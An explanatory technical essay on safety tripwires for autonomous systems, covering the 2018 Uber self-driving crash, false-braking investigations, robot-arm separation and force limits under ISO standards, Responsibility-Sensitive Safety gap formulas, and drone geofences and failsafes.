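On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car by adding its own driving system to a Volvo XC90. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

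The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. The pedestrian was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 s before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) ahead, but the software never correctly identified her.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
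| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
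| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path |

The changing labels did so much damage because each new one erased the object's history. The software predicted movement partly from where an object had been, and after every change it treated the pedestrian as something that had just appeared. It assumed that objects in the "other" class would stay still, because it gave them no expected direction of travel. It normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane. None of these assumptions led the software to predict that she would keep walking across the road, although a few seconds of position data showed her doing so. Even the right label might not have been enough, since the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing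 only from a steady track of someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

With 1.2 s left, the software recognised an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a jerk (the rate at which acceleration or braking changes) greater than 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining.

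In an emergency, Uber's system held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression". It told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

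During that second the car slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. It averaged 41.85 mph (18.7 m/s), so it travelled about 18.7 m (61 feet) while the system suppressed emergency braking.

When the second was over, the system could brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent the collision. If braking could not prevent it, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard just to soften the impact. The alert sounded 0.2 s before impact, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 s before impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 s after impact.

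Police tests suggested that the car could brake at 0.92 g (9 m/s²) on that road. If it had started braking that hard 1.0 s before impact, with the brakes taking 0.2 s to respond, the stopping formula gives an impact speed of about 14 mph instead of 39 mph. The pedestrian would also have had a little longer to get clear.

Uber's rule perversely let the system respond immediately to a hazard that called for braking at 6 m/s² but made it wait a second when the hazard called for 8 m/s². Severe braking is most worth confirming because a false alarm does the most harm, but situations that need it also leave the least time to confirm. The system could have started braking moderately while it continued its checks. One second of braking at 3 m/s² cuts the speed by about 7 mph, which is unpleasant for passengers if the hazard is false but rarely dangerous.

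The delay relied on the operator being attentive, but she was looking down. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times, and the final glance lasted from about 6 s to about 1 s before impact. An alert at the start of action suppression would therefore have made her look up only about 0.2 s sooner. Omitting the alert was a bad design choice, but the lack of braking mattered far more in this crash.

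According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond in time to avoid the crash. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one in autumn 2017, and its supervisors rarely checked video from the camera that faced the operator, so inattention was more likely to go unnoticed. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, weak state supervision, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

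Uber had also switched off a tripwire that might have saved her. It disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and started braking 1.4 s before. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British test centre, tested a real car on a closed track, it either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed substantially before hitting it.

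Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a different design. Volvo's safety systems stayed on, and Uber's radars were moved to another frequency. The software kept an object's history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had shortened action suppression in steps and then removed it. The car could now brake hard even if doing so would only make a crash less severe, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³, which allows braking to reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 s. Each car again carried two people, and a chime sounded if a camera detected that the person in the driver's seat had looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software identified the pedestrian 4.5 s before impact and braked in time.

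Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 m from 25 mph, compared with 29 m from 45 mph, so at the lower speed the software has to judge far fewer distant, ambiguous objects, which are the most likely source of false alarms.

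### Cars that brake for nothing

Uber had good reason to worry about false alarms. If a car brakes for no visible reason and the driver behind slows in the same way after a reaction time, the gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by that reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 s, a sudden loss of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) shrinks the gap by about 13 m. A full stop from 30 m/s shrinks it by 45 m, more than the 30 m available to a driver following one second behind. A false trip that ends quickly is therefore much safer than one that brings the car to a standstill.

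The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has investigated several cases of false braking. The figures below come from its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), on Tesla, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), on Daimler trucks, and *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, on Honda. The figures for a Hyundai recall come from Consumer Reports (2026) and NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026).

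| Vehicles (model years) | Number | Reports | Crashes reported | Outcome or latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y (2021–2022) | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | Investigation closed on 29 June 2026 without action by Tesla |
| Daimler Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks (2017–2022) | about 250,000 | 347 | 24 | Investigation upgraded on 23 October 2025 |
| Honda Insight (2019–2022) and Passport (2019–2023) | about 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Investigation upgraded in 2025 |
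| Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson (2025–2026) | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall announced in May 2026 |

The Tesla case, known as "phantom braking", has by far the most reports and no identified collisions. It concerned cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which NHTSA distinguishes from automatic emergency braking. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which nobody could do in an empty robotaxi. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. That would fit the voting arithmetic, since a second kind of sensor can prevent braking when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, but NHTSA did not say that the switch was the cause.

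Tesla issued software updates in February and March 2022, and incidents eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

The truck reports are fewer but more serious. Of the 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. According to NHTSA, three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance braking system were failing at similar rates, while trucks of the same models with a different system, Wabco OnGuard, had far fewer claims. So trucks can probably have automatic brakes without a high rate of false braking.

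The Honda case involved three crashes and eight reported injuries. In all four Hyundai crashes, another vehicle hit the braking car from behind, as the gap calculation would suggest, and four people were hurt in total. Hyundai traced the fault to front-camera software that could make the car brake too early, and its remedy is a software update.

These counts do not measure the risk per mile, and they cannot be compared closely across makers. Publicity encourages complaints, as it did with Tesla, and drivers are more likely to report false braking that ended in a crash. The counts also leave out collisions that the same systems prevented.

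### Fewer false trips, more misses

Engineers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich have been working on this trade-off in a small emergency braking system for self-driving vehicles. A lidar mounted low on the front bumper watches the area close to the vehicle, where the main roof sensors have blind spots. The first version braked if a single laser point fell inside the monitored zone. It reacted quickly, but insects and dust also set it off.

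Pan, Sotiriadis and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Functional Reliability of Near-Field Monitoring for Emergency Braking in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to make near-field monitoring more selective. They limited the monitored zone to the vehicle's own path, with a length that depends on the vehicle's speed, and added a filter that ignores any object smaller than 0.3 m in all three dimensions. In simulated tests with cubes from 5 to 60 cm wide, the filter cut the false-positive rate from 70% to 0%, and the system still detected every cube that counted as a hazard.

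That result is weaker than it looks because the test defined a hazard as a cube of at least 30 cm, which is also the filter's rule. The test shows that the software can measure cubes correctly, but not that everything smaller is safe to hit. According to the study, a distant object may return too few laser points to show its full size, so the filter can cause new misses, though the object should become visible as the vehicle gets closer.

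With the size filter alone, the software still braked in 46.7% of runs in which the car ahead was travelling at the same speed and 28% of runs in which it was pulling away. After a further change made the software check whether the gap was closing, those rates fell to 4.2% and 0%. None of these runs contained a real hazard, so they could not test whether the change caused misses. All the tests took place in simulation on straight roads.

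A later study, *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026), did measure misses. Its emergency brake monitors a zone that follows curves and usually waits for two or three consecutive scans, at ten scans a second, before braking. It can brake on a single scan if an object is already very close and blocks enough of the path. In 200,000 simulated encounters with a braking car ahead, the brake missed only 0.05% of avoidable collisions. It did much worse in 200,000 encounters where a pedestrian-sized object crossed the path of a vehicle travelling at 3 to 30 km/h, braking falsely in 1.12% of the harmless crossings and missing 24.2% of the avoidable collisions.

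The study defends this balance by arguing that the brake is a last resort and that the main driving system should handle any crossing it can see in time. That is a fair argument while the main system is working, but the brake exists for when it is not. When the brake command did come, an average of only about 0.05 s remained before braking would have been too late. False braking caused no collisions in the simulation, but the simulation had no traffic behind the vehicle.

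The study reports that 97% of the brake commands in the crossing test were correct. That figure depends on how common dangerous crossings are, and in the test 64% of crossings would have ended in a collision without braking. If only one crossing in 10,000 would end that way, about 0.7% of the commands would be correct at the same hit and false-alarm rates.

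## Limits on distance, speed and force around robots and vehicles

Around a robot arm, a tripwire's limit can be a distance, a speed or a force. On the road, it is usually the gap to the car in front. Engineers calculate these limits from assumptions about how fast people and machines can move and how quickly the machine can stop, and most disputes about the limits are over those assumptions.

### Keeping a robot arm away from people

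Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot far enough from people that it can stop before it touches them. The monitor measures the distance to the nearest person, and the tripwire slows or stops the robot when that distance falls below

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) defines the formula's terms. In the example below, a person walks towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. The robot's figures are invented.

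| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h × (T_r + T_s) | The person's travel until the robot is at rest | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| v_r × T_r | The robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance | 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion allowance: how far a hand can reach past the sensor's field before the sensor detects the person | | 0.20 m |
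| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's position | | 0.10 m |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's position | | 0.01 m |
| S | Required separation | | 1.20 m |

The default walking speed is 1.6 m/s when the system does not measure how fast the person is moving. OSHA's rule for presses uses the same value for hand speed.

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the 1.20 m, so the time the robot takes to stop matters more than the distance it covers while stopping. Slowing down reduces both. At 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes, the robot stops in 0.15 s and needs only 0.80 m. Many installations therefore use three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green (full speed), yellow (reduced speed) and red (stop).

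The inputs to a separation distance calculation have to be consistent with each other. *Proximity Perception* works through an example for the UR10e, a common robot arm, and gets a distance of 0.236 m before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position. The example assumes an arm speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 5 cm. But an arm that brakes at a constant rate from 5 m/s in 0.1 s travels 25 cm, which raises the total to 0.436 m. The example also sets the reaction time at 4 ms, two cycles of the robot's control loop, which leaves almost no time for a sensor to detect anyone.

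Fixed zones around the robot's base can stop the arm unnecessarily, even when it is reaching away from the person. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) instead measured distances between points on the robot and points on the person's body. In its demonstration, the robot slowed at 1.58 m and stopped when the operator's head came within 0.85 m. This method restricted the robot less than a fixed stop zone did, and it lets designers set a larger distance for the head than for a hand. However, it needs a camera with a clear view, because an obstruction can make the system misjudge the person's position.

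### Letting a robot touch people

Some jobs require people and robots to work within reach of each other. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below tabulated limits. According to *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), the robot's maximum speed then depends on its mass and shape as well as on those limits.

A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. Treat the body part as a spring with stiffness k. The robot hits it at speed v, and the energy of the impact compresses the spring until the force peaks at v × √(μk). The highest permissible speed is therefore

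v_max = F_max / √(μk)

where F_max is the force limit and μ is the effective mass of the collision, given by 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body.

Suppose a robot with a moving mass of 10 kg hits a 2 kg forearm, where the stiffness is 50,000 N/m and the force limit is 200 N (all invented figures). If the forearm is free to recoil, the reduced mass μ is 1.67 kg and the robot may move at up to 0.69 m/s. If a table behind the forearm stops it from recoiling, the robot's full 10 kg counts and the maximum speed falls to 0.28 m/s.

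The standards set separate limits for transient contact, where the robot hits a person who is free to move away, and quasi-static contact, where it clamps the person against something. Clamping is more dangerous because the motors can keep pushing after the impact. A designer can often remove this danger by moving the table so that the robot can't pin anyone against it.

Whether contact hurts depends on the contact area as well as the force. A push of 100 N exerts 20 N/cm² through a 5 cm² pad but 200 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² corner. Designers therefore round off edges and add padding, but these measures don't help if the robot is holding a knife, even if the arm is slow and light.

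### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

That last point is why the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead. Safety depends on the tool, the workpiece and the task as well as the arm. The previous edition dated from 2011, and the revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

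*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two editions chapter by chapter and is the most useful guide to the changes. The new edition incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066. The separation formula is now in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, keep their old values and are in an annex that is formally only informative. But the main text refers to them and requires the company that installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures. Measuring is much better than relying on a calculation like the one above, which treats the forearm as a spring and ignores the corners of real tools.

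The new edition also divides robots into two classes. Class I covers arms with a moving mass of at most 10 kg, a force of at most 50 N and a speed of at most 250 mm/s. Everything else is Class II. The safety functions of a Class II robot must generally reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Class I robots need only level b, or less than one per 100,000 hours. The 2011 edition set level d for all robots, so small, slow arms can now have cheaper safety systems.

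Other additions protect the values behind a safety envelope. The standard now describes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance, which are otherwise only assumed in the separation formula. It also requires a cyber threat assessment and checksums for safety settings. Someone who could raise a speed limit over the network would enlarge the envelope without anyone on the factory floor noticing.

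### A virtual fence at Chalmers

Students at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to replace a robot's physical fence with cheap sensors. In *Sensor-Based Virtual Fences for Industrial Robot Safety* (2025), Abo Saleh, Grahn and colleagues placed four small lidars around an ABB IRB 1200, an arm with a reach of 0.9 m that cannot sense contact. They used real sensors but simulated the robot's reactions.

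The students calculated the stop zone with a formula from another standard, ISO 13855:

- person's travel: 4.0 m/s × (0.01 s + 0.10 s) = 0.44 m
- intrusion allowance: 1.14 m
- robot's reach: 0.90 m
- total: 2.48 m

The assumed speed of a person approaching the robot is 4 m/s rather than 1.6 m/s, to allow for someone who stumbles towards it. This cautious choice adds only 26 cm to the separation distance. The intrusion allowance adds far more, because the lidars scan about 15 cm above the floor and detect a person's ankles, and an outstretched hand can be well ahead of them.

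A circle with a radius of 2.48 m covers 19 m², which was more than the room allowed, so the students tested stop zones of 1 m and 2 m. In the detection tests, a person walked into the slow zone ten times and the stop zone ten times, and the system detected every intrusion. Twenty successes are not many for a safety function, because a system that missed one intrusion in seven would still pass all twenty trials about 5% of the time.

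False triggers were a much bigger problem. The worst 20-minute recording contained 601, or one every two seconds. They were more common with larger zones and with more of the system's components running. The software already ignored weak reflections and required at least four suspicious readings in a packet of twelve before triggering. But each sensor takes 4,500 readings a second, so a packet spans less than 3 ms, and whatever spoils one reading will probably spoil its neighbours.

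Waiting for confirmation from the next sweep should help more. A lidar of this type takes about 0.1 s per sweep, and someone moving at 4 m/s covers 40 cm in that time. The stop zone is arguably too small even without that wait, because the students measured their 10 ms response time from when a packet reaches the computer, which excludes the time the lidar takes to sweep round to the person.

With these sensors, virtual zones are not a viable alternative to fences, because a robot that stops every two seconds cannot work productively. Abo Saleh and colleagues conclude that virtual zones could be viable, and an earlier study described in their thesis gives the idea better support. In that study, a robot that people interrupted finished its task sooner with monitored zones than with a fence, but the study used a laser scanner costing about 80,000 Swedish kronor.

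### The safe gap between two cars

For vehicles, the best-known counterpart to the separation formula is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its safe gap accounts for the obstacle's motion, unlike the stopping distance in the warehouse example.

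The formula covers the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The front car suddenly brakes at b_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in that time it may even be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at b_r or harder. If both cars start at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the distances are:

- rear car while reacting: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
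- rear car while braking, now from 21 m/s: 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 m
- front car while braking: 20² / (2 × 8) = 25.0 m

The rear car needs 65.4 m to stop and the front car vacates 25.0 m of road, so the gap must be at least 40.4 m. In general,

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

and the required gap is zero if this comes out negative.

The gap depends heavily on how hard the rear car is assumed to brake. Assuming 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s² cuts its braking distance to 36.75 m and the 40 m gap to 22.0 m. Delay has a smaller effect, with each extra 0.1 s adding about 3 m. Delay still matters for cars that rely on remote computers, a case that *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines.

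### Why a car that keeps the gap should not be at fault

No rule can guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a narrower guarantee, that the car will never cause a collision. They turn the legal duty of care into five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

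Their argument for the first rule is by induction. A car sets off only when the gap ahead is safe, so before it can hit the car in front, the gap must first become too small. From that moment, the car has its response time and must then brake at b_r or harder. The formula for the safe gap already allows for this response, even with the front car braking at up to b_f. The gap therefore either becomes safe again or the car stops without touching the one in front, and the same argument applies again. If a rear-end collision happens, at least one assumption must have been broken.

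The same reasoning applies to sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and each must then correct whichever distance became unsafe last. If every car did this, no two would collide.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to confirm that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions. This makes the gap a natural tripwire, and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses the gap to decide when a simple controller should take over from a complex one. The guarantee covers only driving decisions, so it fails if the sensors do not detect the car in front, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out. Distance rules also do not cover situations such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

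The formula also misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) noticed this in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car while both are still moving. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s², with the other figures unchanged. The formula gives a required gap of zero, but the rear car gains 0.75 m during its response time and another 1.1 m before its speed drops to that of the front car, so it needs about 1.9 m. The original proof is still valid because it assumed that the rear car has the weaker brakes, but software that applies the formula to every pair of cars needs a correction for this case.

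### Wet roads, cut-ins and slow traffic

The most serious objection concerns the braking figures. Suppose a car keeps a gap of 22 m, based on braking at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and it manages only 4 m/s². If the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). In practice the wet road affects both cars. If each loses a third of its braking, the required gap is 28 m, and the rear car hits the front car at about 7 m/s. The rear car can still lose more braking than the front car, because it may be on ice while the front car is on cleared road.

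Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the figures should differ for wet roads, ice and snow, and that regulators should set them. For two cars at 25 m/s, with the front car braking at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²), Koopman and colleagues calculate a gap of 40.5 m if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, the gap is 695 m. Nobody would use a car that kept the longer gap on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small domains, such as "flat and dry" or "possible ice", each with its own limits. The proof then holds within each domain, and the uncertainty shifts to whether the car has picked the right one. This helps because a car can switch to cautious limits before it crosses a bridge in near-freezing weather, but it still has to judge the grip of a road on which it has not yet braked.

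*SafeCast* (2025) infers braking and acceleration limits from the recorded motion of nearby vehicles, partly to reduce excessive caution. This seems risky for the front car's maximum braking, since drivers seldom brake as hard as they can and recordings of ordinary driving mostly show weaker braking than the car is capable of.

Another driver can destroy a safe gap in a second by cutting in. Suppose a car moves in 10 m ahead at 20 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². It stops 35 m ahead of where the following car was when the cut-in happened. Even if the following car also brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 38 m to stop under the formula's assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the car cutting in made the sideways gap unsafe, so it must stop moving over. If it does not, the following car must brake or swerve where it can do so without causing another crash. This rule assigns responsibility,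 but it cannot prevent every collision. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, UN Regulation 157, on automated driving on motorways, likewise separates scenarios in which the system must avoid a crash from those in which it can only make the crash less severe.

Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. The figures below are for cars 5 m long travelling at 20 m/s, each keeping exactly the required gap.

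| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 4 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

A busy motorway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour, so the braking figures chosen for RSS determine whether it would relieve congestion or worsen it. The model's defenders use the same arithmetic to argue against extreme caution. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) notes that a car that expected everyone ahead to brake as hard as a race car would be safe but not very useful. Automated cars can also react faster and brake harder than most people, which justifies shorter gaps.

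There are no agreed values for the parameters in the RSS formula. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, in the documentation for its open-source RSS software, describes its own values as suggestions. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the formula to recordings of German motorway traffic, using values tuned to match the local rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 36 m at 72 km/h. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) reviews later versions of the model and warns that one, RSS+, can make cars drive too cautiously. These studies show how often a given set of values would make a car brake, but not whether cars that use RSS crash less.

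In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) addressed the worry about traffic by changing how the car brakes. Conventional automatic emergency braking waits until a collision is one or two seconds away at the current closing speed. A car at 10 m/s that is 3 cm behind another at 9.99 m/s would not trigger it, because contact is three seconds away. Their system would start braking gently as soon as the gap became unsafe and gradually increase the force. Because the braking is gentle, engineers can set a lower trip point than they could with hard braking and leave the system on at high speed.

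They estimate that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but the estimate is based on an assumption that sensors, software and brakes would fail in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations. In crash data, cars with existing warning and braking systems had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

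## Geofences, lost links and flight termination in drones

Unlike a robot arm or a car, a drone needs power to stay in place, and its battery may last only minutes, so hovering is only a temporary response. Drones therefore have a sequence of responses: warn the pilot, hover, fly home, land on the spot and, as a last resort, cut the power. The usual triggers are a low battery, a lost radio link, lost satellite positioning, and a geofence, which is a virtual boundary that the software compares with the drone's position.

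### What each response needs

PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, ranks failsafe responses by severity. Most of the milder responses need more working equipment than the severe ones.

| Response | What the drone does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sends a message to the ground station | The data link, and a pilot who reads it |
| Hold | Hovers, or circles if it has fixed wings | Motors, battery and a position estimate |
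| Return | Flies back to its home position | The same, plus a global position and enough charge for the trip |
| Land | Descends where it is | Motors and a local position estimate |
| Disarm | Stops the motors at once | The autopilot |
| Flight termination | Turns off the controllers and sets the outputs to preset values, which can release a parachute | The autopilot |

If a drone loses its satellite signal during an automatic flight, it tries to return, then to land. If it has no position estimate at all, it descends and drifts with the wind.

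By default, most triggers first make the drone hover for a set time so that the pilot can take over. If the drone loses the pilot's radio signal, it keeps following the last stick position until a timeout expires. With a timeout of 0.5 s, a drone flying at 12 m/s covers 6 m before it reacts. A longer wait prevents a brief dropout from ending the flight, but the drone flies farther or uses more battery in the meantime.

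A drone that turns back at a fixed battery level may be too far away to get home. If a full battery lasts 20 minutes and the drone turns back at 15%, it has 3 minutes left, enough to fly 1.8 km at 10 m/s, so a drone 3 km away cannot return. PX4 can instead compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to return, including the landing and a margin. But if PX4 measures the battery itself and nobody has entered the battery's capacity, which is unset by default, this tripwire never fires, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive.

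The geofence has a similar trap. An operator can set it to terminate the flight, but nothing happens at the boundary unless the operator also changes a separate parameter, which blocks termination by default. This default makes sense because a false trip destroys the drone, but an operator could wrongly assume that termination is enabled.

### When responses conflict

If several triggers fire together, PX4 takes the most severe action. For example, if losing the pilot's controller is set to cause a return and losing the ground station is set to cause a landing, the drone lands when it loses both. PX4's *安全配置(故障保护)*, a Chinese edition of the manual, still describes an earlier rule that ignored the action configured for the second trigger and left the decision to separate code, which might hand control back to the pilot. The current rule is easier to predict, but the order of severity is fixed,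 so landing outranks returning even when the drone is over a lake or a motorway.

Returning home has its own hazards. A drone set to return at a height of 30 m will fly into a 45 m crane in its path. At 60 m it will clear the crane but break a 50 m altitude limit, which may trigger a landing beside the crane. The development version of PX4 plans the return around mapped no-fly areas, but that does not help with a new crane that has not been mapped. A drone flying home into a headwind may also reach its second, lower battery threshold on the way and land wherever it is.

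Drones also need a rule for what to do when a fault ends. In ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, the response to a long loss of signal can continue after the signal returns, until the pilot changes the flight mode, according to *Plane Failsafe Function*. This keeps a drone with an intermittent link from repeatedly turning round, but a pilot who doesn't know the rule may think the link is still down.

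One automatic safety response can also lead to another. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA test in which a Tarot X6 drone surged upwards as its operator switched to automatic flight. Its landing failsafe began, but the drone did not hold its position, and a wind of about 8 knots carried it towards the edge of the test area. The safety pilot tried to regain control, but an independent system called Safeguard cut power to the motors first, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

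### How far inside the limit the boundary must be

PX4's ordinary geofence triggers only after the drone has crossed it, so it has to lie well inside the line that the drone must never cross. If the response is to cut the power, the distance between the two lines should be at least

D = e + v × t + v × √(2h/g) + w

where e is the position error, v the speed, t the delay before the power goes off, h the height and g the acceleration of gravity. The third term is the distance the drone travels forwards as it falls, ignoring the air. The allowance w covers the wind, and the lift from propellers that are still spinning down.

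For a drone flying at 10 m/s and a height of 30 m, with a position error of 3 m and a delay of 0.5 s, the distances are:

- position error: 3.0 m
- reaction: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 m
- fall: 10 × 2.47 = 24.7 m
- allowance for air effects: 6.0 m
- total: 38.7 m

The 6 m allowance is based on two drone falls that Geuther and colleagues measured. A DJI S1000 travelling at 4.9 m/s, about 30 m up, moved roughly 15 m sideways during its 3 s fall, 3.1 m farther than predicted by a calculation that ignores the air. The other drone, a Tarot, went 6.1 m farther than predicted. Both fell in light winds, so 6 m would be too little on a gusty day.

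A drone should normally get the chance to stop before it loses power. The development version of PX4 therefore offers a second boundary farther in, the contingency geofence, where the drone can hover. The gap between the boundaries must cover the braking distance, v²/(2a), plus the distance the drone travels before it starts to brake. For a drone flying at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s², these are 16.7 m and 5 m, which puts the inner boundary 60.4 m inside the true limit. In a field 200 m wide, that leaves a usable strip of 79 m. At 5 m/s the total setback is only 30.5 m, and the strip is 139 m wide.

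Safeguard recalculates these distances during the flight. Young, Dill and colleagues, in *SAFEGUARD*, describe a hard boundary that the drone must not cross, a termination boundary inside it, and a warning boundary farther in still. In one test they sent a drone at 8 m/s towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Each warning made the drone back away, and it tried again twice, more slowly and getting closer each time. In another test the autopilot ignored the warning, as it might in a real fly-away, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone. (Landing stood in for a power cut, to spare the drone.)

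### Why the termination system must be independent

A geofence inside the autopilot usually shares its processor, operating system and satellite receiver. If the autopilot freezes, the geofence freezes with it.

Suppose an autopilot loses control once in 1,000 flight hours, and a termination system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, a drone escapes once in 100,000 hours. If they overlap, as with the rocket sensors, and one in ten of the autopilot's failures also disables the termination system, a drone escapes about once in 9,200 hours, or roughly 11 times as often.

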